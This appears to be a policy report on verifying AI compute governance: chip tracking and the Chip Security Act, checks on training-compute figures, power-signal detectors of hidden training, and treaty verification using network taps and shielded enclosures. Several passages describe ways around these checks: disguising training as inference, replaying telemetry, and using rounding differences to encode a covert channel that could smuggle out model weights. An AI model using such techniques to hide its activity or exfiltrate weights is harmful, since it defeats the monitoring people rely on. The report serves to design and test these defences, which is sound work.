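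The software consists of an open-source program on the customer's servers and a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The program reads data about the chips, without changing anything on them, and sends it to Nvidia. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says the software works with Nvidia's last three generations of data-centre chips (Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin). For Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the software adds cryptographic attestation that the parts are genuine and their configuration is intact. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the software assesses the chips' location from server data and signal delay.

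The H100 and H200 belong to the Hopper generation. If TecnoAndroid's account is right, Fleet Intelligence lacks that cryptographic check for some of the chips that have mattered most to the export controls. The H100 demonstration shows, however, that the hardware can sign its answers. Without a signature, an auditor has to rely on data from software running on a machine that the audited party controls.

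For scale, the largest AI clusters now have at least 100,000 chips each. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or exactly how audits will establish where chips are, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no published procedure or penalty for customers who don't comply. The requirement covers neoclouds, so it wouldn't by itself close the university route C4ADS describes. It also can't show who is using a chip remotely, the problem BIS's November rule addresses.

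Still, a chipmaker has leverage that BIS lacks. Nvidia's customers need its software updates, repairs and next generation of chips, so a threat to withhold them could be quite persuasive. Martin (2026) also notes in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the Fleet Intelligence tool is free. But the company supplying BIS with evidence also wants to sell more chips to the customers it is checking.

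### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been working on a law that would require some form of checking for nearly every advanced AI chip sent abroad. Its sponsors include Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat. Huizenga offered one version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), for the House defence bill in June 2026. It would apply to chips and servers for data centres under entries 3A090 and 4A090 and some related ones, but not to chips inside the United States.

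The text defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include all of these:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic statements that every chip is accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considers reliable, subject to conditions on continuous control of the chips;
- signal timing through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
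- other mechanisms, or combinations, that Commerce finds can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The bill would therefore allow Commerce to rely entirely on human inspectors, even though it is known as a chip-tracking bill. Commerce could also set different requirements for different regions and companies.

The deadlines run from the day the Act becomes law. The dates in the right-hand column assume that this happens in late December 2026.

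| Step | Deadline | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on possible mechanisms and their costs | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes regulations | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Commerce issues the final rule and begins requiring mechanisms | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Commerce reports on whether stronger mechanisms are worthwhile | 2 years, then annually for three years | December 2028 |
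| Commerce may require the stronger mechanisms | up to 2 years after the assessment | December 2030 |

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. Rehman notes that the May 2025 version gave Commerce 180 days, rather than a year, to require the first mechanisms. Huizenga's August 2025 amendment called for a mechanism that "permits location verification" (House Rules Committee, 2025), whereas his June text calls for verification of whether someone has diverted the chip, which an audit can provide. In the version that passed committee in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, the final rule "includes" a duty to notify BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, while in the June text the rule "may include" one.

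Commerce could keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user, and could make companies throughout the supply chain supply the information, but it wouldn't have to. Rehman thinks it should, partly because the record could help verify a future treaty. Commerce could also waive the requirements if it found, among other things, that they unduly burdened American competitiveness, but it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

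The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*, and the Senate put it into its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. As of November 2026, the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, gave the last approval that negotiators needed to include it in the final defence bill. Eastland, who reported this for Bloomberg, wrote that the text had changed little and could be released within days. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill and the President had to sign it, but enactment was likely because Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

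### Is it feasible?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". PC Gamer's *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs* (May 2025) reported that Nvidia had said publicly that it couldn't track its products after selling them.

Foster gave a different account to MIT Technology Review in November. He said that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, they reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays the interview, adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm it. Foster is a former particle physicist, so he is unlikely to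 have misunderstood the method, but he is also a sponsor of the bill and the only named witness.

Nvidia's later conduct supports him to some extent. The company had already confirmed to Reuters that Fleet Intelligence could show which country a chip was in, although it wouldn't say whether that could prevent smuggling. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that in October Nvidia avoided MIT Technology Review's question about tracking, replying that the diversion found so far was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had. Less than two months later, Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers.

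But Fleet Intelligence shows only that location reporting is feasible when the customer installs the software. An anti-smuggling system also has to work for years when the customer doesn't want it to, on hardware that the customer can take apart. Nvidia's announcement provides very little evidence about whether that is feasible. The number of chips already covered doesn't help, because it counts installations rather than attempts to cheat.

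The Association's objection is therefore reasonable if it means that nobody has shown a tamper-proof tracker working at scale. But it is a weak objection to the bill, because the June text requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment. Audits would meet that requirement, since people have long been able to count the machines in a building.

### Objections about security, privacy and trade

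Nvidia opposes such measures with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A kill switch would let somebody disable a chip remotely, and the concern is that an attacker could learn to use it too. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the Act "explicitly forbids these mechanisms".

That overstates what the text does. It says that nothing in the section may be construed to *direct* Commerce to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch, mechanisms that meaningfully undermine its security, or location mechanisms that need physical changes to the hardware. So the Act wouldn't oblige Commerce to demand a kill switch, but this clause doesn't prohibit Commerce from seeking one under another power. Opponents can also point to the stricter bill Foster plans for 2027, under which an advanced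 chip would have to verify a licence before it could connect.

A timing check alone reveals which chip answered and roughly where it is, but nothing about the customer's work. Fleet Intelligence began as a performance monitor, so it sends Nvidia considerably more data, though customers can read its source code to see what it collects. The privacy objection is therefore stronger against the system Nvidia now requires than against the one the bill describes. A government record of every chip's location would also be a target for foreign intelligence services. Under the June text, Commerce would have to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when it designs the stronger mechanisms, and allow for countries whose laws restrict sending data abroad.

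The commercial objection is harder to answer with engineering. Industry executives said compulsory tracking would discourage export deals, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the bill with a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. He voted for that law, and says foreign manufacturers responded by marketing satellites without American parts. He also notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

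The bill's supporters predict the opposite. The findings in the original bill, Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), suggest that reliable checks could allow more flexible controls and larger, faster shipments to partner countries. Under the June text, Commerce would be asked to recommend such changes, but none are guaranteed. For a Malaysian cloud company that already needs a licence, sending an occasional signal to a server in Singapore might be a small burden in return for a quicker decision. A buyer that doesn't need a licence would gain much less. The satellite comparison also seems a little stretched, since the 1998 law changed what exporters needed permission to sell, and this bill mostly concerns what happens after the sale.

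### The specialists, and what a regulator must test

| Method | Specialists | What the regulator should be able to test |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records | Corporate and customs investigators, with an engineer who can identify servers and parts | Whether serial numbers in a buyer's records match the maker's shipping data |
| Site inspection | Server and data-centre engineers, with a statistician to draw the sample | Whether the selected machines contain genuine, working chips |
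| Signal timing | Network engineers, cryptographers, firmware and hardware-security engineers | The shortest possible signing time, the landmarks' clocks and the protection of the key |
| Vendor software | Software and firmware security engineers | Whether the software reports a chip that testers have moved or tampered with |

BIS wouldn't need a large staff for every row. It could hire contractors to visit sites and let a cloud company run the landmark servers. But it would need some evidence about the system's errors that didn't come from the vendor. For example, it could run a blind test by having a cooperative data centre move a few servers without telling Nvidia, then checking whether the software reports the move.

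False alarms would need just as much attention. If a system checks 100,000 chips every day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, it produces 100 false alarms a day. Someone who understands networks has to work out which alarms come from a damaged cable and which deserve a visit, or the staff will learn to ignore all of them.

The June text would also require Commerce, as part of its assessment of stronger mechanisms, to estimate what it would cost to defeat them at scale. This much more difficult test involves buying chips, trying to extract their keys and alter their firmware, and calculating how much cheaper the second attack is than the first. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate for the committee's version of March 2026, estimates that the bill would add work for BIS equal to ten full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million through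 2031. It lists writing regulations, processing licences, identifying unlicensed exporters and preparing reports, but not a laboratory.

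## How can a regulator check how much compute a developer has used?

A regulator can confirm that 10,000 chips are in their declared building without knowing how the owner has used them. That use matters because several AI laws base a developer's duties on the number of operations used to train a model. Developers calculate this number themselves, and checking it requires arithmetic, access to records and sometimes electrical measurement.

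### Why laws count training compute

Legislators want to put the heaviest duties on developers of the most capable models without burdening every small developer. Training compute is a rough guide to a model's ability, and a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas tests of ability have to wait until the model exists.

The European Union's *AI Act* presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in this class, and the Commission can add models that fall below the threshold. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold as technology changes. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory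 threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to doing so, although tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months.

US state laws use a threshold ten times higher. *California SB 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and applies once a developer starts a training run intended to be that large. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted a law with the same threshold in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that it also requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

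These laws do little to check the compute figures they depend on. California requires developers to publish details about a new model, including its release date and the languages it supports, but not its compute figure. New York requires large developers to file their names, addresses and owners, and lets its new office in the Department of Financial Services decide what else to ask for. The Illinois audits apply only to developers that the law already covers, so a company that wrongly puts its model at 9 × 10²⁵ operations might never be audited. California's legislature seems to have anticipated the problem. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, with the aim of making them verifiable by outsiders.

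### Two ways to calculate the figure

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) have an annex on estimating training compute. One method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the training software calculates how to adjust the parameters, for a total of about six. For the annex's example, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

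The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, and its developer reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With 37 billion parameters, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU threshold. Using all 671 billion would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly place the model far above the threshold.

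The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

This multiplies the number of chips by the time in seconds, the chip's peak speed and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 H100s for 30 days. The annex takes 989 trillion operations a second as the H100's peak, so at 40% utilisation:

10,000 × 2,592,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP

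At 30% utilisation the result is about 7.7 × 10²⁴, and the developer has no extra duties. Those duties begin at 39% utilisation.

An accountant could confirm the number of chips and the dates from invoices, and anyone can look up the chips' peak speed. Utilisation is harder, because it depends on how long the chips wait for data from each other, how often machines fail and how well the engineers wrote the software. Both 30% and 40% are believable. Meta reported 38% to 43% for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024.

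"Utilisation" also has a second meaning. The standard monitoring software for Nvidia chips displays "GPU utilisation", which is the share of time in which the chip was running any program at all. This can be close to 100% while the chip does arithmetic at a third of its peak speed. An official who put that figure into the formula would overestimate the compute used and find almost every large developer over the threshold.

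A specialist can check a claimed utilisation against the training speed, which the software normally logs. If the model in the example is dense and has 100 billion parameters, the cluster would process about 6.6 million tokens a second at 40% utilisation and 4.9 million at 30%. Over the month, that comes to about 17 trillion or 13 trillion tokens, and the developer's data records should match one of these totals.

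The two methods can also check each other. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours on H800s for V3's main training run. At the H800's peak speed, which is the same as the H100's, that would be 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model-based estimate was 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the chips must have run at about 35% of peak, which is normal. If the figure had been 5% or 90%, an examiner would have known that one of the reported numbers was wrong.

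The European Commission (2025) lets developers choose their estimation method, provided they document their assumptions and the result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. This margin is sensible for estimates made before training ends, but it is wide enough to cover most of the dispute in the example. A developer that honestly reported 7.9 × 10²⁴ would be within the margin even if the true figure were 1.02 × 10²⁵.

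### What belongs in the count

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. An H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts all operations equally, unlike the US export rules. If the developer in the example trained with 8-bit numbers at 30% of the 8-bit peak, the total for the same month on the same chips would be about 1.5 × 10²⁵. That is over the threshold, although 30% of the 16-bit peak would be under it. A utilisation figure is therefore of little use to a regulator unless the developer says which peak speed it refers to.

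Using Nvidia's headline speeds would double the compute total, just as it doubles the TPP, because those speeds assume that the chip can skip zeros. The annex doesn't mention this shortcut, known as sparsity, but its H100 example uses the dense speed, which doesn't assume it.

Some of the operations that chips perform don't count toward the legal total. To save memory, training software often throws away intermediate results and calculates them again later, and the guidelines exclude this repeated work. If the software recalculates everything, the chips do about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, so a hardware reading of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations would correspond to a legal total of 9 × 10²⁴.

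Failed runs need more judgement. The Commission doesn't count experiments that helped a model only by teaching the staff something. But if a developer abandons a run and uses its half-trained parameters to start the next one, the earlier compute does count. An examiner would have to trace which saved copy of the model came from which run. When a machine crashes, the software goes back to the last saved copy and repeats the work done since. The hardware method includes the lost hours unless somebody subtracts them, while the model method leaves them out.

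Synthetic data is text that one model generates for training another. If the data isn't public, the developer must count the compute used to generate it, including any text later discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count all 100. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 100-billion-parameter model that generates 10 trillion tokens uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That could push a training run of 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP over the threshold. The developer could get back under it by publishing the data, because the guidelines exclude publicly accessible synthetic data.

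In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and the training software strengthens whatever led to good answers. Suppose the same 100-billion-parameter model writes 20 trillion tokens of attempts and learns from a quarter of them. The writing takes 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the learning 3 × 10²⁴. Applying 6 × P × D to the tokens it learned from would miss more than half of the total. The annex excludes the training of separate models that score the attempts, but doesn't discuss the attempts. They probably count, because the annex's general rule is to include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Chips also run at a much lower share of their peak speed while writing, because they spend most of the time waiting for data from memory. A single utilisation figure for the whole process would therefore be wrong.

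The California and New York definitions include reinforcement learning but give no method of calculation and don't mention synthetic data. The same model could have different totals under EU and California rules. *Training compute thresholds*, a study for the EU on measuring and verifying training compute, calls for standardised methods.

### What outsiders can see

Cloud companies' billing records cover everything in the hardware formula except utilisation, which is enough for a regulator to establish that some developers stayed below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Even at full speed, H100s working with 16-bit numbers need about 2.8 million chip-hours to reach it, so a customer that rented 2 million chip-hours and used 16-bit numbers cannot have crossed it with those chips. With 8-bit numbers, the minimum is about 1.4 million chip-hours.

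Checking compute from bills works only if the regulator can see all of them, because a developer can rent from several companies and also use its own chips. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers' large training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Electricity meter readings also put an upper limit on how much compute a developer could have used. The 1,250 servers that hold 10,000 H100s would use about 9,200 megawatt-hours in 30 days at full load. If the meter recorded half of that, many of the chips were idle for much of the month or weren't there. Power is a poor guide to utilisation, though, because a chip waiting for memory still draws a lot of current.

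An analyst can count the cooling units and transformers in a satellite image of a site and estimate how much power it could use. The image doesn't show whether the chips inside are training a model or answering customers' questions. Network traffic is a better clue, because a chatbot service exchanges data with its users all day, whereas most of the traffic in a training run stays between the chips. A site that draws 50 megawatts and sends almost no data outside is more likely to be training a model, but it could also be generating synthetic data. A regulator would need equipment on the switches inside the building to see the traffic between the chips.

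### Telling training from other work

Several studies from 2026 try to identify what a chip is doing from its physical behaviour. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that chips already provide about once a second, such as power and temperature. They collected data from 93 training workloads (59 of them disguised as something else), 40 inference workloads and 19 workloads unrelated to machine learning. Their detector averaged 98.2% accuracy across twenty families of disguise, each of which it had not seen before, but was only 42.6% accurate on the hardest family.

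A dishonest operator could replay old readings from an innocent job more easily than disguise the real one, because the readings pass through the operator's own machines, as they do with Fleet Intelligence. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, therefore clamped a probe around the power cable of an H200 and measured the current directly, ten million times a second.

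They made 930 five-second recordings, covering seventeen language models and twenty-five other kinds of work. Their detector sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it. It scored 0.955 out of 1 on a second measure, which weights the three classes equally so that good results on a common class can't hide failures on a rare one. Training is recognisable mainly because the current drops at regular intervals, when the chip stops to update the model's parameters. The current drops because the update is limited by memory speed rather than arithmetic.

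They then made 680 recordings in which they used four strategies to try to make training look like inference. They tested a detector on each strategy after training it on the other three. It caught three of the strategies at least 99% of the time. It caught the remaining one between 48% and 88% of the time, depending on the model, and an additional rule raised this to at least 98%. The disguises cut training speed by between 28% and 69%, so a job that normally takes a month could take more than three months.

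These are good results for a new method, but the conditions were favourable. All the recordings came from one chip, and the largest model had 21 billion parameters. The researchers also set up the training so that every recording contained at least one complete update. A very large run may go longer than five seconds between updates, in which case a regulator would have to record for longer to be sure of capturing one.

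A regulator also can't use the 97% figure directly. Training made up 510 of the 930 recordings, while a commercial data centre may be doing mostly inference. If the detector wrongly flagged 3% of honest inference recordings, a hall with 10,000 chips would produce 300 false alarms in one round of measurements. Requiring two alarms in a row would cut that to about nine if the errors are random. But if a customer's model always looks like training, a second measurement will repeat the error.

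One electricity meter for a whole data centre would be easier to install than 10,000 probes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests a way to detect training from the whole site's electricity use. In a training run, thousands of chips work and pause together, so the site's power rises and falls at a nearly regular rhythm. The detector tracks that rhythm even if it drifts and smaller jobs are running in the background. But the study used simulated power traces, generated with a mathematical model that other researchers had developed to study the stability of electricity grids. The results are a reason to try the method at a real data centre, but they can't establish its error rate there.

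A regulator may often have the easier task of checking whether a machine is doing what its operator declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) addresses this task and cites recordings from an H200 in which short episodes of training are hidden in a declared inference service. Knowing the declared job helps because the examiner can run the same job on a trusted chip and compare the two signals.

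All of these detectors may misclassify reinforcement learning. While a model is writing its attempts, the chip is doing inference, and a detector that judges five seconds at a time would label it that way. Ansari warns that training and inference may become harder to separate as the two converge. Even a perfect detector only sorts the hours into categories, so somebody still has to convert those hours into FLOP with the formula above, including the utilisation.

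### What the EU can demand

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the office can request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also have a model recalled from the market.

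For compute, the power to request information matters most. Annex XI of the Act already requires developers to document the compute, training time and energy that a model took. The energy figure sounds like an independent check, but a developer that doesn't know it may estimate it from the compute, in which case the two will agree even if both are wrong. A good request would ask for records that different people and systems produced for different purposes:

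| Record | What it helps to check | Who can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud bills and chip inventories | Number and type of chips, hours of use | An accountant, with help on chip models |
| Job-scheduler logs | Which chips worked on which model | A cluster engineer |
| Training logs | Tokens per second, crashes and restarts | An engineer who has trained large models |
| Model settings and data records | Active parameters, tokens, synthetic data | A machine-learning engineer |
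| Electricity readings | Whether the chips ran for as long as claimed | A data-centre power engineer |

A developer could falsify any one of these, but it would be much harder to falsify all five consistently. If the AI Office still had doubts about utilisation, it could ask the developer to run the same software on the same kind of cluster for an hour while an engineer watched the speed. The Commission's guidelines don't list entering a data centre among its powers over these developers, so this test would probably depend on the developer's cooperation.

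The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered model safety and security, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. Neither set seems to have been about compute.

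The Commission is building secure environments in which to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and Mätzler reports that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing. Testing a finished model shows what it can do, which is arguably more important than how much compute it used, but reveals very little about how many operations it took to train. Few developers come near the threshold today, so the AI Office could manage with a handful of people who can read a training log, and could borrow them from outside when it needs them.

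### Keeping the developers' secrets

Developers object that checking a compute figure means revealing how they built the model. This is a serious objection because the parameter count and the amount of data are the core of a training recipe, and high utilisation comes from years of engineering that a rival would like to copy. The total compute reveals much less than the numbers used to calculate it.

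The laws protect developers' confidential information mainly through secrecy rules. The European Commission promises to keep what it obtains confidential, as the AI Act requires. California and New York let developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, but developers must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. These rules protect developers' secrets from competitors but are less help if somebody hacks the regulator.

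A regulator can reduce that risk by collecting less information. An engineer could read the logs and repeat the calculation on the developer's premises, then leave with only the total and a signed opinion. The developer could also hire an independent auditor, as in Illinois, and the regulator would see only the auditor's conclusion. Under both arrangements, the result depends heavily on one person's competence because nobody at the agency can repeat the work. An auditor paid by the developer also has a reason to keep it happy.

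Physical probes may put a developer's secrets at greater risk, even though they never touch the model or its data. As Gargiulo and Kulp point out, other researchers have used similar signals to reconstruct the structure of neural networks and even their parameters. A regulator might reduce this risk by using a probe that is too slow to record most of the fine detail, since Gargiulo and Kulp's detector worked nearly as well when they kept only one measurement in every 256, or about 39,000 a second. They didn't test whether someone could still recover a developer's secrets from the slower signal, and the regulator would need a hardware-security engineer to find out before asking anyone to install the probe.

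## What would checking an AI agreement between states require?

A regulator can order a developer to hand over its training logs, but one state can't order another to do so. An AI treaty would therefore need verification methods that both sides accept in advance. Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP. Each would want evidence that the other wasn't using its chips to break the limit, but would refuse to show the other its models, its training data or any military work that runs on the same machines.

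According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the state doing the checking (the verifier) has to confirm that the other state (the host) ran the computing jobs it declared, and that those jobs followed the rules. It also has to rule out undeclared jobs in known data centres and the existence of large secret ones. The paper's proposals cover only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, so most universities and small companies could carry on as before.

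How hard an agreement is to check depends on what the states agree to. Harack, Trager and colleagues (*Verification for International AI Governance*, 2025) think states could already verify a promise to pool resources for a joint project, because the partners would see how the project used those resources. They think states cannot yet verify a rule about the work done in national data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They expect verification for AI-enabled weapons to be limited even then.

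States can't yet rely on checking the models directly. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) concludes that techniques for understanding a model's inner workings can't reliably prove anything about the model to another party, and names compute as one of the most promising things to verify instead.

### From one scheme to several layers

Yonadav Shavit published an early detailed scheme in 2023. A chip's firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in its memory, and developers would keep enough records of each training run to show how it produced that snapshot. Inspectors would collect snapshots from some of the chips and check them against the records. States would also monitor the supply chain for chips so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

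Shavit's scheme relies heavily on firmware that the host can't alter. Baker and colleagues spread the risk over six layers: security features in chips, taps on network cables, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. If a cheat had a 30% chance of getting past each of three independent layers, it would have a 2.7% chance of getting past all three. Real layers are not fully independent, because one corrupt technician could disable both a camera and a network tap.

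### Declaring chips and inspecting sites

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a hypothetical agreement under which each state would tell an international organisation the location, specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip and every machine that makes such chips. Chips of data-centre quality would be allowed only in factories, data centres, storage sites and disposal sites, or in transit between them for a limited time.

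Inspectors would then visit the declared sites. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), they would check that a site's total computing power is below the agreed limit, that all its chips are approved models, and that its training records are in order. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that they could compare the site's power draw with what the declared chips should need, since extra power use might mean there are hidden chips.

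Inspectors could do most of this today with the sampling methods used for export checks, but they lack a trustworthy list of chips to sample from. An export official can consult Nvidia's shipping records, but the United States has no comparable records for chips that Huawei designs and Chinese factories make. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, and acknowledge that chips already in use would be a challenge.

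A verifier could also estimate how many chips a factory has made. A standard silicon wafer has room for about 60 chips the size of an H100. If a factory processes 10,000 wafers a month and between 40% and 60% of the chips work, it produces 240,000 to 360,000 working chips a month. The difference of 120,000 chips is enough for one of the largest clusters in the world, and only an engineer with semiconductor manufacturing experience could narrow the range.

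### Recording what leaves the data centre

A secret training run is of little use to its owner if the results can't leave the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, therefore designed a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world:

1. The device computes a hash of each block of data that passes through. A hash is a digital fingerprint that nobody can practically turn back into the data.
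2. The verifier receives only the hashes and records when they arrived. The host keeps the data.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and asks for the data behind them.
4. The host sends this data to a secure facility. Computers there confirm that it matches the hashes, then repeat the declared job to see whether it gives the same output.
5. The verifier learns whether the job passed.

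The host can't invent a more innocent job at the fourth step, because the verifier already has the hash of what the chips sent. If the host has falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record.

Someone has to build the secure facility. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together, where neither can see the other's data. Baker and colleagues describe a version in which the verifier supplies and protects the chips, while the host controls what information leaves the room.

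Repeating an entire training run would take as much computing as the run itself, so the verifier would repeat randomly chosen parts. Suppose the host saves the state of a run at 1,000 points and the verifier repeats 30 of the stretches between them. For a month-long run on 10,000 chips, that is the equivalent of running 300 chips for a month. The verifier has a 96% chance of noticing if the host has faked a tenth of the stretches, but only a 26% chance if it has faked one in a hundred. Baker and colleagues warn that a host might also be able to fake records that pass this test, and that researchers still have to develop further tests to detect them.

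### The rounding problem

Computers round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. AI chips often change the order to save time. A language model given the same question twice may therefore occasionally produce a different word, so a verifier who repeats the job has to tolerate small differences.

A dishonest host can exploit that tolerance by choosing between acceptable words so that the choices encode a hidden message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaks about 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second. At that rate, the host could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days, inside what look like ordinary answers to customers.

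The remedy is software that always does the calculations in the same order. According to Cankaya and colleagues, DeepSeek released such software with its V4 model in April 2026, supposedly with little loss of speed. The host would also have to record exactly how it grouped its customers' requests, because the grouping affects the rounding.

### What engineers have built so far

Stock exchanges and military networks already use most of the parts in Cankaya and colleagues' device, but nobody has tested the whole design. The team's simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports that groups are planning small demonstrations with off-the-shelf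 components.

Taps inside the data centre would reveal more than taps at its edge, because they would capture the data that chips exchange while working, but they are harder to build. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, puts the upfront cost of edge taps below 0.01% of the data centre's cost, but expects that internal taps will need to be introduced gradually. Baker and colleagues say that the strongest version, which would record everything that passes between chips, requires changes to proprietary hardware beside the chip.

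A simpler device limits traffic instead of recording it. Training needs much faster links between chips than inference does, so capping the speed between groups of chips should block large training runs and leave a chatbot service working. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, tested this on real AI chips. Its paper *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports that such limits separate training from inference, and that a group called Amodo built a prototype in 2026 using programmable network cards. A cap protects secrets well because nobody has to look at the data. But it suits only a rule that bans large training runs at a site, because it couldn't distinguish a permitted run from a forbidden one.

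### Enclosures and seals

A network tap is of little use if the host can get data out another way, such as through radio signals, floor vibrations, or tiny voltage changes in power cables or cooling water. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) proposes metal enclosures around groups of racks, filters on the cables, jamming, sensors to detect unexpected signals, and unannounced inspections.

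Under the proposal, the verifier can tolerate slow leaks, because at 5 kilobits a second, a model with 70 billion parameters of 8 bits each would take more than three years to leave the building. MIRI estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% of what the cluster costs. The estimate is based on three weeks of research, and its author is unsure whether inspectors who took hardware apart would find everything a capable state had hidden in it.

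The worst-case leak through rounding is 8,000 times larger than 5 kilobits a second, so there is little point in sealing the walls that tightly until the host's software gives repeatable answers.

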